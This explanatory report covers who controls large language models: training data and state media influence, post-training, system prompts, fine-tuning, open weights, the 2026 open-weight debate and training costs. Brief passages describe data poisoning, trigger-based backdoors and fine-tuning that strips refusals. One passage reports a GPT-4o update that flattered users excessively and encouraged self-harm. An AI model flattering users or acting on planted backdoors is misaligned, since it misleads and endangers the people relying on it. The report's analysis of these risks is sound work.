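# Who can shape the behaviour of large generative models: training cost, data poisoning, fine-tuning and open weights

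## How a model's behaviour is set, and who has access at each stage

A large generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video after training on a very large collection of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A chatbot's answers depend on billions of numbers adjusted during training and on the text the model receives when it is used, rather than on a script written in advance. Several parties can affect those numbers or that text: the company that trains the model, the people who wrote the text it learned from, businesses that adapt it and, for some models, anyone who downloads a copy.

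A user might ask a chatbot whether Ruritania, a hypothetical country, is a democracy. Ruritania holds elections and its government calls it a democracy, but most foreign observers disagree. Each stage in making and using the model can push its answer one way or the other, and different people have access to each stage.

### Pretraining

A language model passes text through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that the model performs better. A finished model is in practice a very large file of weights, plus a much shorter program that combines them with the input.

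In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one) in text taken mostly from the web. It computes a probability for every word that could follow, and is penalised for giving the actual next word a low probability. Suppose the text reads "Ruritania is a democracy", and after the first three words the model assigned "democracy" a probability of 0.05. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.0; at a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. A single sentence barely changes the weights, but over billions or trillions of examples they come to hold a kind of statistical record of which words tend to follow which in people's writing.

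For Ruritania, that record depends on who has published about the country, how much, and in which language. Text in the national language may come largely from the national press, while English text comes more from foreign newspapers and reference works, so the same model can give different answers in the two languages. A government could therefore affect the answers of foreign chatbots without dealing with the companies that make them. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigate this route in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026).

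People can publish text on the web without anyone's permission, but developers decide what goes into the training data. They choose the sources, filter out some of the content and remove duplicates, which makes it less effective to post the same article in a thousand places. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for Olmo 3, whose training data are public. A broad, lightly filtered collection of web documents took up 90 per cent of the computation in pretraining. The remaining 10 per cent went to a smaller collection of higher quality, with the same task of predicting the next token. A page about Ruritania therefore had to pass a first selection to be used in pretraining, and a stricter one to be used again near the end.

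This stage produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the question about Ruritania, it may continue with a sensible answer, or with four more questions, as if the first came from a school exam.

### Post-training

After pretraining, the developer trains the base model further so that it answers questions. This post-training also sets the model's tone and what it refuses. One common method is to train on example conversations, again by next-token prediction. In another, people or other models compare two answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues list 3 gigabytes of example conversations and 810 megabytes of comparisons, together less than a thousandth of the 4.05 terabytes in the main pretraining collection.

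This material is small, but it can decide the form of the answer on Ruritania. If the developer's guidelines call for balance on contested political questions, and the raters follow them, the model will tend to produce a paragraph on elections, courts and press freedom, with a note that the government and foreign observers disagree. With other guidelines, the same procedure could produce a flat "yes" or a polite refusal. It is less clear how much post-training changes beyond the form of the answer. Ceron and colleagues start from the hypothesis that most learning happens in pretraining and that post-training mainly refines the result, unless the developer deliberately changes something.

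Only the developer and those who can give it orders, above all its owner, have access to this stage. The work depends more on people to write and rate examples than on computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stage as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive.

### System prompt and retrieval

The public uses a finished model through a product. The company that runs the product, called the operator, may be the model's developer, as with ChatGPT, or a bank that pays for access to someone else's model and uses it for customer service. The operator can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. These instructions don't change the model's weights. The model processes them as it does the user's own words, as text that alters the probabilities of what comes next. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer questions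 about political systems with the government's own description could change the answer about Ruritania for every user of that product, but for nobody else.

Operators who use a model through a developer's service must work within the developer's limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models and users when they conflict. OpenAI's firm limits override an operator's instructions.

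Developers also use system prompts themselves, including on political subjects. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events were too recent for the training data of its model Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic described them in the model's system prompt, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The passage includes an instruction to give a fair account of the controls rather than personal opinions. Developers can also use a prompt to fix a problem quickly. Anthropic found that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become somewhat worse at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the prompt of its own chatbot, claude.ai. Another company that builds on the same model with its own prompt does not automatically get such a fix.

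Retrieval means fetching documents while the model is answering, so that the answer draws on them as well as on training. The operator chooses where the documents come from. For Gemini 4 Neon, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Google Search, Google Maps, a web search for enterprises and two outside search services, Parallel and Exa. Whether the answer on Ruritania relies on a ministry's website or on a report by election monitors may depend on which page the search service ranks higher. Retrieval gives people who write web text a second, much faster way to influence answers, because a page that goes online in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon.

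Separate filtering software can also block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour in practice also depends on the "harness", the program that connects it to tools and tasks.

Image generators pass through similar stages. They learn from captioned pictures rather than running text, and the training task often differs from next-word prediction, but developers still select the data, refine the model afterwards and add instructions and filters. A request for "a politician giving a speech" leaves as much room for influence as the question about Ruritania, because the picture has to show a person of a particular age, sex and dress.

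### Closed and open models

Changing a model's weights requires access to them or the cooperation of someone who has access. With a closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and everyone else sends requests and receives output. An outside business can only write a system prompt and choose sources for retrieval. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for abuse, and withdraw or replace the model.

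Some developers of closed models also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a small dataset and the developer trains a finished model further on it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises customers to upload at least 100 to 500 examples. Customers can then use the altered model on Google's servers, but they never receive its weights. The original model, which everyone else uses, does not change. Within the limits of Google's terms and safeguards, a newspaper could use this service to get a chatbot that answers in its house style and perhaps reflects its politics.

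Customers have this kind of access only as long as the developer offers it. Of the two large providers, Google Cloud made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, while OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped organisations that had never used the service from starting fine-tuning jobs, and in July it did the same for those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

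An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A current example is *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Many people call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the phrase overstates how much most developers disclose, since they usually keep back the training data or parts of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot retrace how the model was made. Many releases come with a licence that forbids certain uses, though the paper notes that developers often have little means of enforcing it.

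Whoever holds the weights can do nearly everything that the developer does after pretraining: fine-tune the model, write any system prompt without a chain of command above it, and leave out the filters. A developer that releases the weights can no longer decide who gets access, monitor use or roll back the release, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which itself releases open-weight models, so hostility to openness is unlikely to explain the point. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision, because copies will remain elsewhere even if the websites that host the files take them down. Such takedowns do stop casual users.

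Hardware and reach limit the holder's power. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Holders can rent machines, but Tse and colleagues still expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from actors with substantial computing power and expertise. Smaller models need much less hardware. A holder also changes only their own copy and has to persuade other people to use it, whereas a developer that alters a popular chatbot changes the answers in millions of conversations overnight.

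Theft could also give a thief roughly the same access to a closed model that anyone has to an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025.

| Stage | Who can act | What they need | What could change in the answer on Ruritania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: writing the text | Authors and publishers of web text | Pages that developers collect and their filters let through | How often "democracy" follows the country's name, and in which language |
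| Pretraining: selecting the text | Developer, under its owner | Very large sums, data and computing power | Which sources count, and how much |
| Post-training | Developer, under its owner | Example answers, raters, moderate computing power | A plain verdict, a balanced account or a refusal |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Paying customer | A small dataset and the developer's permission | The answer in the customer's own version |
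| Fine-tuning of open weights | Anyone who holds the weights | A small dataset, hardware and skill | The answer in that copy and in copies of it |
| System prompt | Operator | A few sentences, and either a developer's service or a copy of the weights | The line taken in one product |
| Retrieval | Operator; authors of the documents | A search service; a page that it ranks highly | The facts and sources that the answer relies on |

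### Four measures of influence

Someone with access to a stage may still be unable to do much with it. Cost, precision, durability and visibility are useful measures for comparing the routes.

Shaping a model's behaviour can take money, data, computing power, skilled labour and permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading model from scratch, while an operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Permission can matter more than the other requirements, because a customer with money and an excellent dataset still cannot fine-tune a closed model if its developer does not sell fine-tuning.

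An influence is precise if it changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. Someone who tries to make a model describe Ruritania's elections more favourably may also make it more favourable to every other government, or give it the tone of a press office on unrelated topics such as recipes. Developers face this problem as much as outsiders do, because they all work on weights in which many behaviours are mixed together. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, but its wording can still affect conversations it wasn't meant for.

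Durability is the degree to which a change survives what happens to the model later, especially further training. An instruction in a system prompt lasts until the operator changes it. A hosted fine-tuned model lasts no longer than its base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with its customers' fine-tuned versions. What a model learns in pretraining must survive post-training to reach users, and the developer may replace the whole model after a year or so. However, a web page in the old model's training data can also enter its successor's if it is still online and still passes the filters. An altered open-weight model may stay in circulation as long as anyone keeps a copy, though the next person who fine-tunes it may undo the alteration, intentionally or not.

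Visibility is whether other people can tell that someone has influenced a model and, if possible, who did. The system prompt is written in ordinary sentences, but often only part of it is public. Anthropic publishes a core prompt for Claude, but Willison points out that the published text omits further blocks on web search, memory and other tools. Training data are harder still to examine, because few developers disclose them in full. With open weights, outsiders can run as many tests as they like, and no developer can quietly change the model between tests. Inspecting the file itself is of limited help, because it holds only numbers, with no labels showing which subjects they relate to.

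## Three views of where control lies

Researchers, companies and governments mostly agree about who has access to each stage of making a model, but not about whose access matters most. Some place control with the few organisations that can pay to train a frontier model (one of the most capable at its release), and with the owners and governments that have power over them. Others place it with whoever supplies text in bulk, whether or not they do so with chatbots in mind. A third group holds that control passes to anyone who can modify the weights, though its members disagree about whether that is welcome. Many of the clearest statements of these views come from a public dispute over open-weight models in July 2026.

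### Control by those who can pay for training

If a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a small number of organisations choose its training data, write the guidelines for its post-training and decide what it refuses. Everyone else works from the finished model. James Landay, who directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, writes in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that a few firms decide who gets access to closed models, at what price, and whose values the models carry. He expects those values to be narrow, because labs that train mostly on their own data, in their own language and under their own assumptions will bring one culture's outlook into other people's daily lives, whether or not they intend to.

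The open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, contains a similar argument about concentration. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was a response to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) has about 270 names, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

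The signatories write that putting advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They also say closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If so, a mistake or a deliberate change at one company would affect every business that relies on its model, and those businesses might not notice. The signatories are concerned mostly with price and dependence, and hardly at all with what chatbots say about politics, but the same few companies would have control over both. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run open models.

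This view includes governments because every developer operates under some state's laws. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company concluded that it had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls 18 days later, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Landay regards the episode as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip. The episode is direct evidence that a government can withhold a model, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what a model says, since the order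 did not require any change to the models' answers.

The signatories propose publishing the weights as a remedy, but sceptics reply that this does not shift power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued this in *Nature* in 2024, and Whittaker (2026) repeats the argument in *Open Source*, an interview with the AI Now Institute and its partners. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, whose own software is open source. She says that "open source" in software meant precise rights to reuse and modify code, and that those rights arguably did spread power. AI companies then adopted the term and benefited from its good reputation. But she argues that modern AI models depend on concentrated data and computing power, and that even an open one needs "huge amounts of data, labor, and infrastructure". The largest companies also have distribution networks, economies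 of scale and the ability to set the tools and standards that others use.

Downloading an open model provides none of that. Someone who changes the model's answers still has no search engine, phone or office software through which to offer it to the public. Whittaker accepts that open models have some uses. A factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data confidential, and Signal uses a small one to blur faces in photographs. But she disputes that such uses break up the concentration.

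American politicians who worry about China have reached a related conclusion. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that a company which adopts a model also takes on the influence, priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. Other firms may adapt the model, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from, and the committees' chairmen expect it to keep its original training and behaviour. A developer that gives away its weights would then lose control over the copies but keep some influence over what they do. The chairmen also expect companies that adopt these models cheaply to end up in a costly dependence on them. Newer licences from Chinese developers already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

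The sceptics' claim that control does not move at all is too strong. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, found that power among open-model makers had shifted from American companies towards community developers and Chinese companies. Landay's answer to this kind of shift is "Same concentration of power, different flag". That description fits the shift towards Chinese companies better than the shift towards community developers.

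Open releases also continue only as long as the companies that train the models, and their governments, allow them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging "open source and openness" and ensuring "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads the speech as a sign that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. A crackdown would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, but it could prevent the release of a successor.

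### Control by those who supply the text

Waight and colleagues think the debate about ownership has missed a different source of power. In *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article about their research, they note that recent episodes involving the Chinese company DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, xAI's chatbot Grok have drawn attention to who owns and trains the models. They describe how a government can influence models without going through their owners. The government directs what its newspapers print, the text spreads across the web in the national language, developers collect it, and the models learn from it.

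This argument doesn't require AI companies or governments to have planned the effect. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, says in Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) that the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to "curry favour" with governments, or that governments control their media with chatbots in mind. A censor who rewrote a newspaper story in 2005 was thinking of its readers, and the effect on a chatbot twenty years later is a by-product. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Hannah Waight objects to the idea that AI learns from the internet "in some neutral way", since institutions and power have already shaped what is there. The team calls this institutional influence.

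A developer chooses its sources, but leaving out the state's text is harder for some languages. Suppose Ruritania's government funds a news agency, and every local paper reprints the agency's reports free of charge. A developer that wants its model to write good Ruritanian needs a lot of Ruritanian text, and much of what it finds will be agency copy. Discarding that copy may leave the model bad at the language, but a model trained on it learns the government's phrases along with the grammar.

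Further support for this view comes from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the separate problem of keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. The paper describes filtering at this scale as deceptively difficult because of its cost, its errors and the number of languages on the web. It also reports that researchers find it hard to remove or substantially change knowledge once a model has absorbed it. If the same holds for a government's account of itself, a developer that lets that text into the training data may not be able to train it out afterwards.

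Waight and colleagues support their argument with six studies. One finds Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the government scripts or curates, wherever it appears, in a public training dataset. Another finds that commercial chatbots answer more favourably about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers describe their comparison across 37 countries as correlational and rely on the Chinese case for evidence of the mechanism.

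The paper concludes that states and other powerful institutions, whose influence on models began as a by-product of their hold on the media, now have stronger reasons to use that hold deliberately to shape what models say. Smaller actors could attempt something similar through data poisoning, which means planting text in training data to change the resulting model. A poisoner might try to change a general opinion the model expresses, or to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because a poisoner may have only a laptop rather than a state's thousands of journalists, the chances of success depend on how little text is enough to change the model.

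### Control by those who can modify the weights

The signatories of the July letter value open weights mainly because customers can adapt a model to their own needs, run it wherever they like, keep what they build and avoid being locked into one provider. Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, goes further in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company argues that the people who do a job are the ones who know what AI should do in it, so they should be able to adapt models themselves. It accepts that every model, including its own, carries the assumptions and biases of whoever trained it, and holds that open weights let others inspect and revise those choices.

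This is close to a direct reply to the House committees, which treat the maker's influence as something a business inherits. Landay would accept only part of it, because a user can download the weights and change them but still can't see what the model was trained on or why it behaves as it does.

Many governments are drawn to open models because they want independence. Chatham House describes how mistrust of American data law pushes middle powers towards open models and domestic computing capacity. The CLOUD Act, a US statute of 2018, allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when the data are stored abroad. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted 184 government-backed projects for national self-reliance in AI across 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one at the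 start of 2023. Most are data centres and other infrastructure. Among the projects that build models and disclose what they build on, most fine-tune a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American.

A growing number of governments don't trust this arrangement. About 40 per cent of the model projects now train from scratch, because their governments fear that foreign providers may cut them off. All of these models are far behind the frontier. But after the canton of Ticino fine-tuned one of them, Switzerland's Apertus, to translate confidential documents, it did that job better than Meta's Llama Scout. The figures show what governments believe about adaptation and dependence, but not how much control a ministry gains over a model that someone else trained.

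The same transfer of control worries people who study misuse. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's trained refusals. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored an earlier version. It cannot do the same for copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others have downloaded. But in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper also says that open models "diffuse power and influence", and that it is hard to overstate how beneficial this is.

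Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business of selling access to closed ones. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

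Amodei fears models that have dangerous capabilities. People could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. When such a model has open weights, it is very difficult to apply guardrails or monitor use, and once released the weights "cannot be withdrawn". He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce these dangers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He adds that the testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

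The signatories of the letter had already accepted this premise, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They disagree with Amodei about the consequences. They expect a broad community of researchers to find weaknesses and build safeguards, and they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks the opposite outcome is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions in advance. A test could show whether a given model provides that kind of help, but it could hardly show whether society as a whole gains more from defenders with open models than it loses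 to attackers.

Thinking Machines suggests a middle way, in which access widens in stages and hosted fine-tuning comes between ordinary use of a closed model and release of the weights. The provider could still watch for abuse and revoke access, so customers would gain rather little independence from it.

### Where the views are compatible

The three views describe different parts of one process, and all of them can be true of the same model. In a hypothetical case, an opposition newspaper in Ruritania downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own archive. The company that trained the model determined how capable it is and how it answers by default. The government's news agency supplied much of the Ruritanian-language text from which it learned about the country. The newspaper changed the model's tone and perhaps some of its opinions. The company, the agency and the newspaper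 may all influence how the model answers when asked whether Ruritania is a democracy.

Many people in the debate hold more than one of the views. The letter's signatories think trainers have too much control over closed models, and that customers can regain it when the weights are open. Amodei fears what anyone might do with the most capable open weights, but he calls this his secondary concern. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government will train a more powerful model than any in the United States, and he considers it irrelevant whether its weights are open. Such a government might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security service. He therefore gives priority to keeping advanced chips out of China, which makes sense only if control over training matters a great deal.

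The routes can also strengthen one another. If a handful of models serve most of the world, a text that gets into their training data reaches far more people than it would if use were spread across a thousand small models, so concentration among developers makes influence through text more valuable. Open weights can spread that influence further, since everyone who builds on a released model starts with whatever it learned in training. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, and that a single actor along the way can introduce a harmful behaviour or a backdoor.

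### The points in dispute

The views conflict when two parties want different answers from the same model. Which of them prevails depends on six questions of fact.

One question is whether cheap adaptation outweighs costly training. If a few hundred examples and a little money can change what a model says about a subject, then spending on training gives a developer a more capable model and a head start, but little lasting control over the opinions the model expresses. Sceptics can reply that whoever adapts a model still depends on someone else for the next one. The cost of training may also be a weaker barrier than it seems because of distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it.

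It is also unclear how precisely owners can steer their models. Landay's worry about whose values a model carries would be greatest if a company could instil whatever values it wanted. But Casper and colleagues describe the relation between training data and a model's eventual abilities as unclear, and they report that attempts to edit a single belief in a model often generalise poorly or alter other beliefs. Even an owner with a very large budget faces that difficulty. Roberts' point about intent also applies, because when a chatbot's political answers vary with the language of the question, nobody at the company may have intended it.

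Control also depends on how much planted text an attacker needs and whether that amount grows with the model. If planted text must make up one document in a million, an attacker needs 1,000 documents in a training collection of a billion and 10,000 in a collection ten times as large, so influence takes more work as models learn from more data. If a fixed number works regardless of the collection's size, the work stays the same while the number of people who use the model may rise. A state-run press could produce enough text in either case, but a lone poisoner would much prefer a fixed number. The answer therefore decides whether influence through text is mainly a power of large institutions or one that almost anybody has.

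The effects of planted or absorbed text must also survive post-training. If most learning happens in pretraining, as Ceron and colleagues suppose, a model could keep much of what it took from the web and express it more politely. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent work that filtering out whole scientific fields before training gives a model durable safeguards, whereas filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a readiness to help with harmful requests, does not. A model needs extensive teaching to learn a missing field, but it can apparently pick up rudeness fast even if it never saw rude text. Political favourability could resemble either scientific knowledge or rudeness in this respect. It is similarly uncertain whether a maker's influence stays in a model after others have adapted it, as the House committees claim.

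Even people who favour openness disagree about whether outsiders can detect a change to a model. The signatories expect wide access to expose hidden faults, while Landay thinks that outsiders without the training data can only observe a finished system and guess. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Researchers have methods for identifying which model another was derived from, some of which use only the weights. Finding out that a model has learned to behave differently after a certain phrase is harder, because the tester doesn't know which phrase to try.

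The last question is whether governments can use the law to control a model after its release. One letter from Washington was enough to take a closed model out of use, but a government can't reach everyone who holds a copy of an open one. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Governments can still put pressure on businesses that use the models, and American officials have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese ones, according to a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A company with a website and customers has reason to comply with such a rule, but someone who privately runs an altered copy to attack a bank does not. If the law can't reach that person, a government's best opportunity to act is before the weights are published,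 while the developer still has the only copy.

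## What it costs to train or copy a frontier model

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train. Outsiders can estimate it if they know the model's size and how much text it was trained on, because most of the money goes on running chips for weeks or months. These estimates matter to the dispute over who controls models, because controlling a model matters less if rivals can cheaply train one that is nearly as good.

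### From weights and tokens to dollars

The first step is to count calculations. When a model processes one token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training the algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about four more. The usual rule of thumb follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

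The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is a useful example because its developer published the numbers needed to estimate its training compute in a technical report. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

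The next step is to convert operations into chip time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives the top speed of Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, as 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for low-precision arithmetic. No chip sustains that speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves between 15 and 35 per cent of the top speed. At 25 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed 2.4 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, so the estimate is about 13 per cent too low.

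The simplest way to price those hours is to use the cost of renting the chips. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour, which gives a little under $5.6 million. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3. Someone who knew only the model's size and number of training tokens would get estimates from $2.6 million to $12 million using the two ends of Denain and Wu's ranges. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a $5 million run from a $500 million one, but not to rank two similar models.

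A company that owns its chips still has them after a training run, though they are worth less because better ones have come out, so the value they lose is a better measure of its cost than the price of renting them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, count the value a run's chips lose while it lasts as a cost of the run. In their model, the value initially falls at a rate of about 32 per cent a year, and a year-old chip is worth 72 per cent of its original price. Suppose that each of DeepSeek's chips, with its share of the server, was worth $30,000 at the start. The run took the equivalent of 318 years on a single chip, so it used up about $3.1 million of hardware. Electricity adds less than $400,000, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of about $3.4 million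 is well below the rental figure. Cottier and colleagues likewise found that cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average.

### How the cost of the largest runs has grown

Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University traced the growth of training costs, building on estimates from Stanford's 2024 AI Index. Cottier and colleagues' June 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, covered 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when it was released. The cost of the final training run, counted as lost hardware value plus energy, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A later version of the paper narrowed the set to 41 models and found the same rate. In that version, the most expensive run was GPT-4's at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.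 If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Costs have risen faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. It also reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while each dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more performance than the year before. These figures are consistent, since five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. Chips are getting cheaper, but developers are spending the savings and much more on larger training runs.

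The highest public estimate of training cost for a named model appears to be about $490 million, for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Calculations based on rental prices and on depreciation both give about that figure. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, about 88 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The chip-hour figure is an informed guess based on what was known about the previous Grok and on xAI's often vague statements about how much it had scaled up.

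No comparable figure exists for the leading models of 2026. In July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart that follows Epoch AI's database, still put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If costs had grown 3.5 times a year since Grok 4, the largest run would now cost well over $2 billion. The lack of a billion-dollar run in the database may be due more to secrecy than to lower spending, because the database can only include models about which enough is known to estimate their cost.

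### Why the final run understates the price of entry

Each of these figures covers only one successful training run. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to see which methods work, generates artificial training data, and abandons some attempts. A newcomer has to pay for that work too, unless it can learn the results from someone else.

Denain and Wu estimate how large this hidden part is. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it went on the final runs of models that it released, such as GPT-4.5. The share was also low at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those accounts with estimates for the models that each company released about three months after the spending.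 Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40 per cent of its estimated training cost belongs to one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, well-prepared run. Even so, only a very large error would make the final run account for most of the cost at any of the companies.

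Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computing power of its final training run, whereas OpenAI's spending in 2024 was about ten times the cost of its final runs. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models that are never released. The larger ratio is probably the better guide for a would-be competitor, since nobody can know in advance which experiments will matter.

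Developers must also pay for staff and hardware. Cottier and colleagues found that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up between 29 and 49 per cent of the development cost of four well-known models, one of which was GPT-4. GPT-4's training run used $40 million of hardware and energy, but the machines cost about $800 million to acquire. A developer can rent machines instead, but only if an owner is willing to rent them out.

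DeepSeek had said in its own report that its $5.6 million covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments, but in early 2025 many people took it as the price of building a model that could compete with the best American ones. If final runs took up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at the other three companies, the full amount would be between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. The run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and buying the chips would have cost $61 million at the $30,000 each assumed above. DeepSeek also trained other models on its machines, so no single total is the right one. The low figure shows how cheaply a skilled team with a working method could carry out the last step, but not how much it cost to find that method.

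Leading developers now spend far more than these amounts. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. These sums include the cost of answering customers' requests, so they overstate what Anthropic spends on making models. But customers also help pay for the next model, and a newcomer without customers lacks that income.

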